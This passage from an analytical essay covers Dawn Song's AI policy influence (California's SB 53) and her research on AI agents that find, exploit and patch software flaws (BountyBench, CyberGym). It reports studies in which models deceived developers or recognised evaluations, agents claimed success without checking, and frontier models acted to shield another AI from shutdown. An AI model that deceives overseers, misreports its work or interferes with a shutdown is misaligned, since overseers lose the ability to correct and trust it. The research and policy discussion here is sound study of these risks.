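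The working group kept the emphasis on marginal risk but took a broader view of evidence, saying that policymakers should consider predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. The group pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great harm. It described thresholds for regulation as "often imperfect but necessary", a more accepting view than that of the 2024 proposal.

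They also found that the evidence of severe risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. They cited other tests in which models strategically deceived their developers or could often tell when they were being evaluated, but described these effects as "currently benign". They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but did not endorse a particular bill.

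Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and PYMNTS's *AI Regulation Gains Momentum With California's New Law* puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. In *What They Are Saying*, released just before Newsom signed, Wiener's office said developers would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California only requires companies to report such deception, which the Beijing red lines would forbid. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties, but creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

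Governor Newsom's office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the law as "responsive to the recommendations in the report". Li, Chayes and Cuéllar agreed that it moved the state towards the principles they had set out. Newsom and Wiener both had political reasons to credit an expert panel, but the law does overlap substantially with the recommendations. Some of the shared ideas predate the panel, since SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protections and safety requirements. Song's contribution is harder to establish. She helped lead the 2024 proposal and advised the working group, but neither Newsom's nor Wiener's office names her, and advisers do not necessarily shape the final recommendations.

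According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, OpenAI and business groups opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy instead, while Anthropic backed the bill. Another objection is that disclosure takes too long. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for wanting transparency laws first and stricter rules later while also expecting very powerful AI within a year or two. The same objection applies to the approach Song helped to develop, because companies have to produce the evidence, and legislators then have to study it and pass another law, before the danger arrives.

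Two of her co-authors have since put more weight on preparing society for AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience to failures and misuse the most neglected defence against AI risks. The 2024 proposal had included resilience under its fourth priority.

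Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning if AI becomes able to automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. They criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Song did not co-write the essay, and none of its four theses calls for red lines.

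## Her research on AI agents and cyberattacks

The 2024 proposal called for studies of marginal risk (the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools) and for early warning of dangerous abilities. Song has since worked on both in her own field. She and her colleagues have compared what AI offers attackers and defenders and tested how well AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in real software.

In *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security* (Song, 2025), a five-minute talk that February, she said she strongly believed cybersecurity would be one of the biggest areas of AI risk. Attackers already have many motives and do great damage, and AI could lower their costs. The coding skill that helps a developer find and fix bugs also helps an attacker. At the time, she thought AI was most useful to attackers for deceiving people, and she said it "still has limited capabilities" against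 machines. By November, in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), she described a drastic increase in what agents could do to software.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Song was the senior author of the study behind both talks, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025). The team divided a cyberattack into seven steps, from gathering information about a target to stealing data or causing damage, and defence into five, from testing software in advance to installing repairs. For each step, they looked for evidence that AI had made a difference and graded what they found on a four-level scale: no effect, research only, early real-world use, or large-scale use.

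In the April 2025 version, only the final step of an attack and attacks on people reached the top level. The researchers cautioned that most reports describe the damage but not how the attackers caused it, which could hide AI's part in the earlier steps. For attacks on people, they cited a 260% rise in voice phishing (fraud by phone) between 2022 and 2023. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Defenders were using AI to test software and detect intrusions, but the researchers found few real cases of AI repairing a flaw and no work on using it to install repairs.

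They predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. One of their reasons was that attackers and defenders can use many of the same abilities. For example, a tool that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in someone else's. This alone doesn't favour either side, so the forecast depends mainly on the differences between attacking and defending.

An attacker needs one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developers have a 99% chance of fixing each one. The chance that at least one remains is

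1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker still has to find that flaw, and a well-designed network has several layers of protection behind the flaw. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that large organisations can afford such layers and have far more computing power than most attackers.

Repairs also take time, because developers have to test a patch, make sure it doesn't break other programs and get it onto every machine. Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to do this. Attackers can start using unreliable AI sooner than defenders. If an AI-generated attack fails, they can try again or pick another target, whereas a faulty AI-generated patch could shut down the system it was meant to protect.

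Guo and colleagues thought defenders could eventually gain the advantage. Developers might give defenders new models first, AI might write and check patches automatically, and software might become so secure that finding a new flaw would cost more than most attackers could afford. They didn't say when this might happen, which makes the forecast hard to refute.

### BountyBench

Many companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws that had earned between $10 and $30,485 each and rebuilt the 25 systems that contained them. Song, who was at Berkeley, was the only researcher on the paper not from Stanford.

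They gave eight agents three kinds of task: finding a flaw without being told where it was, exploiting a flaw from a description, and patching it. They generally counted a flaw as found if the agent's attack worked on the flawed system but not on a repaired copy. A patch counted if it stopped a known attack and the software still worked. Each agent had up to three attempts.

Finding flaws was by far the hardest task. The best agent at it, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, found five of the 40, or 12.5%. It exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. Anthropic's Claude Code exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%. An agent the researchers had built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the most, 67.5%.

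The commercial coding agents were therefore better at defence than at attack, which seems to contradict the forecast. But BountyBench stops once a patch works in the laboratory, so it doesn't measure the long wait that follows in a hospital. The percentages also come from different tasks, so a higher score for patching doesn't mean that defenders would win.

Song said in November that agents could earn "tens of thousands of dollars" from such bounties. According to the paper, Codex with o3 found flaws worth $3,720 and wrote patches worth $14,152, for a total of about $17,900. Nobody paid this money to the agents, because people had already reported the flaws and collected the bounties.

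### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built at Berkeley from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs and records the ones that cause a crash. In the main task, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the program before the fix but not after it, so it gets no credit for triggering a different flaw that the fix left in place.

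Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among the models run without extended reasoning, at 17.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. Song reported in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, had scored about 28%. These scores came from one try per flaw. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirty tries at each flaw, and its score rose to about 67%.

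If every flaw were equally difficult and every try independent, 30 tries at 28% would almost always succeed:

1 − (1 − 0.28)³⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The measured 67% is much lower because some flaws are far harder for the model than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 100 flaws the model triggers 24 on every try, 47 on 8% of tries and 29 never. One try at each flaw would trigger

24 + 47 × 0.08 ≈ 28

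and 30 tries would trigger

24 + 47 × (1 − 0.92³⁰) ≈ 67

On these numbers, an attacker or defender with a bigger budget would get most of the middle group but would need a better model for the last 29.

The agents also discovered zero-days, flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software. They found 10 while trying to reproduce known flaws, and another 25 when Wang and colleagues had them search 431 projects. That makes 35, the number Song gives, although the paper's abstract says 34. Song said that finding one often cost only a few dollars, even though the software had been through years of automated testing. The researchers reported all the zero-days to the maintainers, who had patched 10 by the time of the paper.

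Scores have since risen a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology company that tracks the results. Tech Jack Solutions notes that Anthropic used its own test set-up, so different conditions explain part of the gap between this score and GPT-5's 22.0%. In June, Song congratulated OpenAI on another model's progress, in a post republished as *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark* (2026).

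Developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, now report CyberGym scores when they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, cited the Berkeley team's 2025 work in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) and argued that the latest models' ability to find flaws was in line with earlier trends. If so, CyberGym provided some of the early warning that Song had asked for.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

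CyberGym measures only whether an agent can trigger a flaw. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later test from Song's group, an agent receives a program with no hint about what is wrong and has to find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it without breaking anything else. In an easier version, the researchers show the agent the flaw and ask only for the repair. They limited each run to $10 and 90 minutes.

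| Model | Repairing a flaw it was shown | Finding, proving and repairing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

The older model from each company attempted 615 tasks and the newer one 920, so comparing them gives only approximate results. The cost limit also limited the performance of the expensive Claude models. Without it, Opus 4.6 completed the whole job 62.6% of the time.

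Most of the improvement came from finding flaws, an ability attackers can also use. Agents that failed once usually failed again in the same way unless the researchers explained what had gone wrong. This is another reason why 30 tries achieve less than the simple calculation suggests. Some patches stopped the crash but left the underlying defect, and some agents claimed success without checking. Shi and colleagues recommended that people review the patches before using them.

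The agents often repaired a different flaw from the one in the historical record. GPT-5.4's patch fixed the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of all tasks, about a third of its successes. This gives some support to the 2025 study's hypothesis that attackers and defenders who search the same code with AI may find different flaws. Defenders could then fix everything they found and still miss the flaw an attacker was using.

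Both CyberGym tests cover only memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs. These errors cause many serious security problems, but the scores are weak evidence of how well a model can exploit stolen passwords or badly configured networks. Newer models also do better on benchmarks than on real systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on a test called ExploitBench. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several zero-days in real software and hardware with no planted flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest.

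### The forecast in 2026

In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine made almost the same forecast as Song's group. They expected AI to favour attackers in the near term and possibly defenders later, because an attacker's work is easier to speed up than coordinating repairs across an organisation. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since the National Academies thanked Song for her input and cited her group's research.

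In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

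This fits the prediction that AI would lower attackers' costs. It also suggests that the main weakness was still slow or careless defence, and that few attackers needed an AI system to discover something new. But a count of attacks doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gained more from AI, because it leaves out the attacks that AI helped to prevent.

The best evidence that frontier AI helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared them with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The number of flaws the American firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for their reports, found about half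 as many flaws in the American firms' code and more in the code of other companies, so some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the project.

Mosk's finding is valid only if the two groups of firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. If so, it shows that AI can help defenders a great deal within months, at least when they are rich, skilled and have early access. Guo and colleagues had recommended such access to shift the balance towards defenders. They also expected defenders with few resources to benefit least at first, and neither Mosk nor the Centre gives reason to think that hospitals now install patches much faster. The forecast therefore looks right for slow organisations but too pessimistic for firms like those in Glasswing.

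A head start also doesn't last. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), noted the argument that GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. The National Academies doubted that restricting access could work for long, because capable open models keep spreading. The British report that attackers were using such models supports that doubt.

### Monitoring, secure software and teaching

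Song has proposed that researchers monitor these abilities together. Berkeley RDI set up the Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory, an open platform that collects benchmark results for attack and defence, so that developers and policymakers can follow changes in AI's abilities. In 2025 her group found very few good tests of the later steps of an attack. That June, a project she leads to measure AI's ability across all the steps received a gift of $3.39 million over three years, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025).

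A good test of how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks could also help someone build a better attacker. Shi and colleagues acknowledged this risk and said they had used only flaws that developers had already disclosed and fixed. This protects users who have installed the fixes, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the tasks to improve an agent.

Song's preferred long-term solution is software that is secure from the start. In formal verification, a programmer states what a program must never do and then proves mathematically that it never does it. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, while a patch removes only one known flaw. But the proofs are laborious to write. Guo and colleagues noted that experts spent tens of person-years on the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, and that updating software means rewriting proofs. Song hopes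 AI can write both the code and the proofs.

Formal verification would give defenders an advantage that attackers couldn't easily copy, but only for software that someone has rewritten and verified, and only against the dangers named in the specification. It is also much harder to apply to AI. Guo and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car, for which nobody can precisely specify correct behaviour in every situation. Song's altered stop signs exploited the same kind of problem, which formal verification doesn't yet solve.

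She also teaches people to build agents. Her free online course on large language models covered using AI to prove theorems, and Berkeley RDI runs competitions and a summit on agents. These programmes spread skills needed for defence, many of which are also useful for attack.

### Peer-preservation

Song has also studied a danger that involves no human attacker. In the conference paper *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), she and her co-authors reported that frontier models sometimes acted to protect another AI model from shutdown. This behavior is closer to the loss of control described in the IDAIS statements than to anything in her cybersecurity tests.

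Critics objected that the test's set-up had shaped the result, since a model may simply follow cues in an artificial scenario. The researchers replied that they did not claim the models had any genuine motive. That is a reasonable defence, because a system that interferes with a shutdown is a problem whatever the reason, but it doesn't establish how often a model would do this in ordinary use. A replication then found no significant difference between how models treated AI and human peers. This weakens the idea that models have a special loyalty to other AI systems, although it doesn't rule out a difference.
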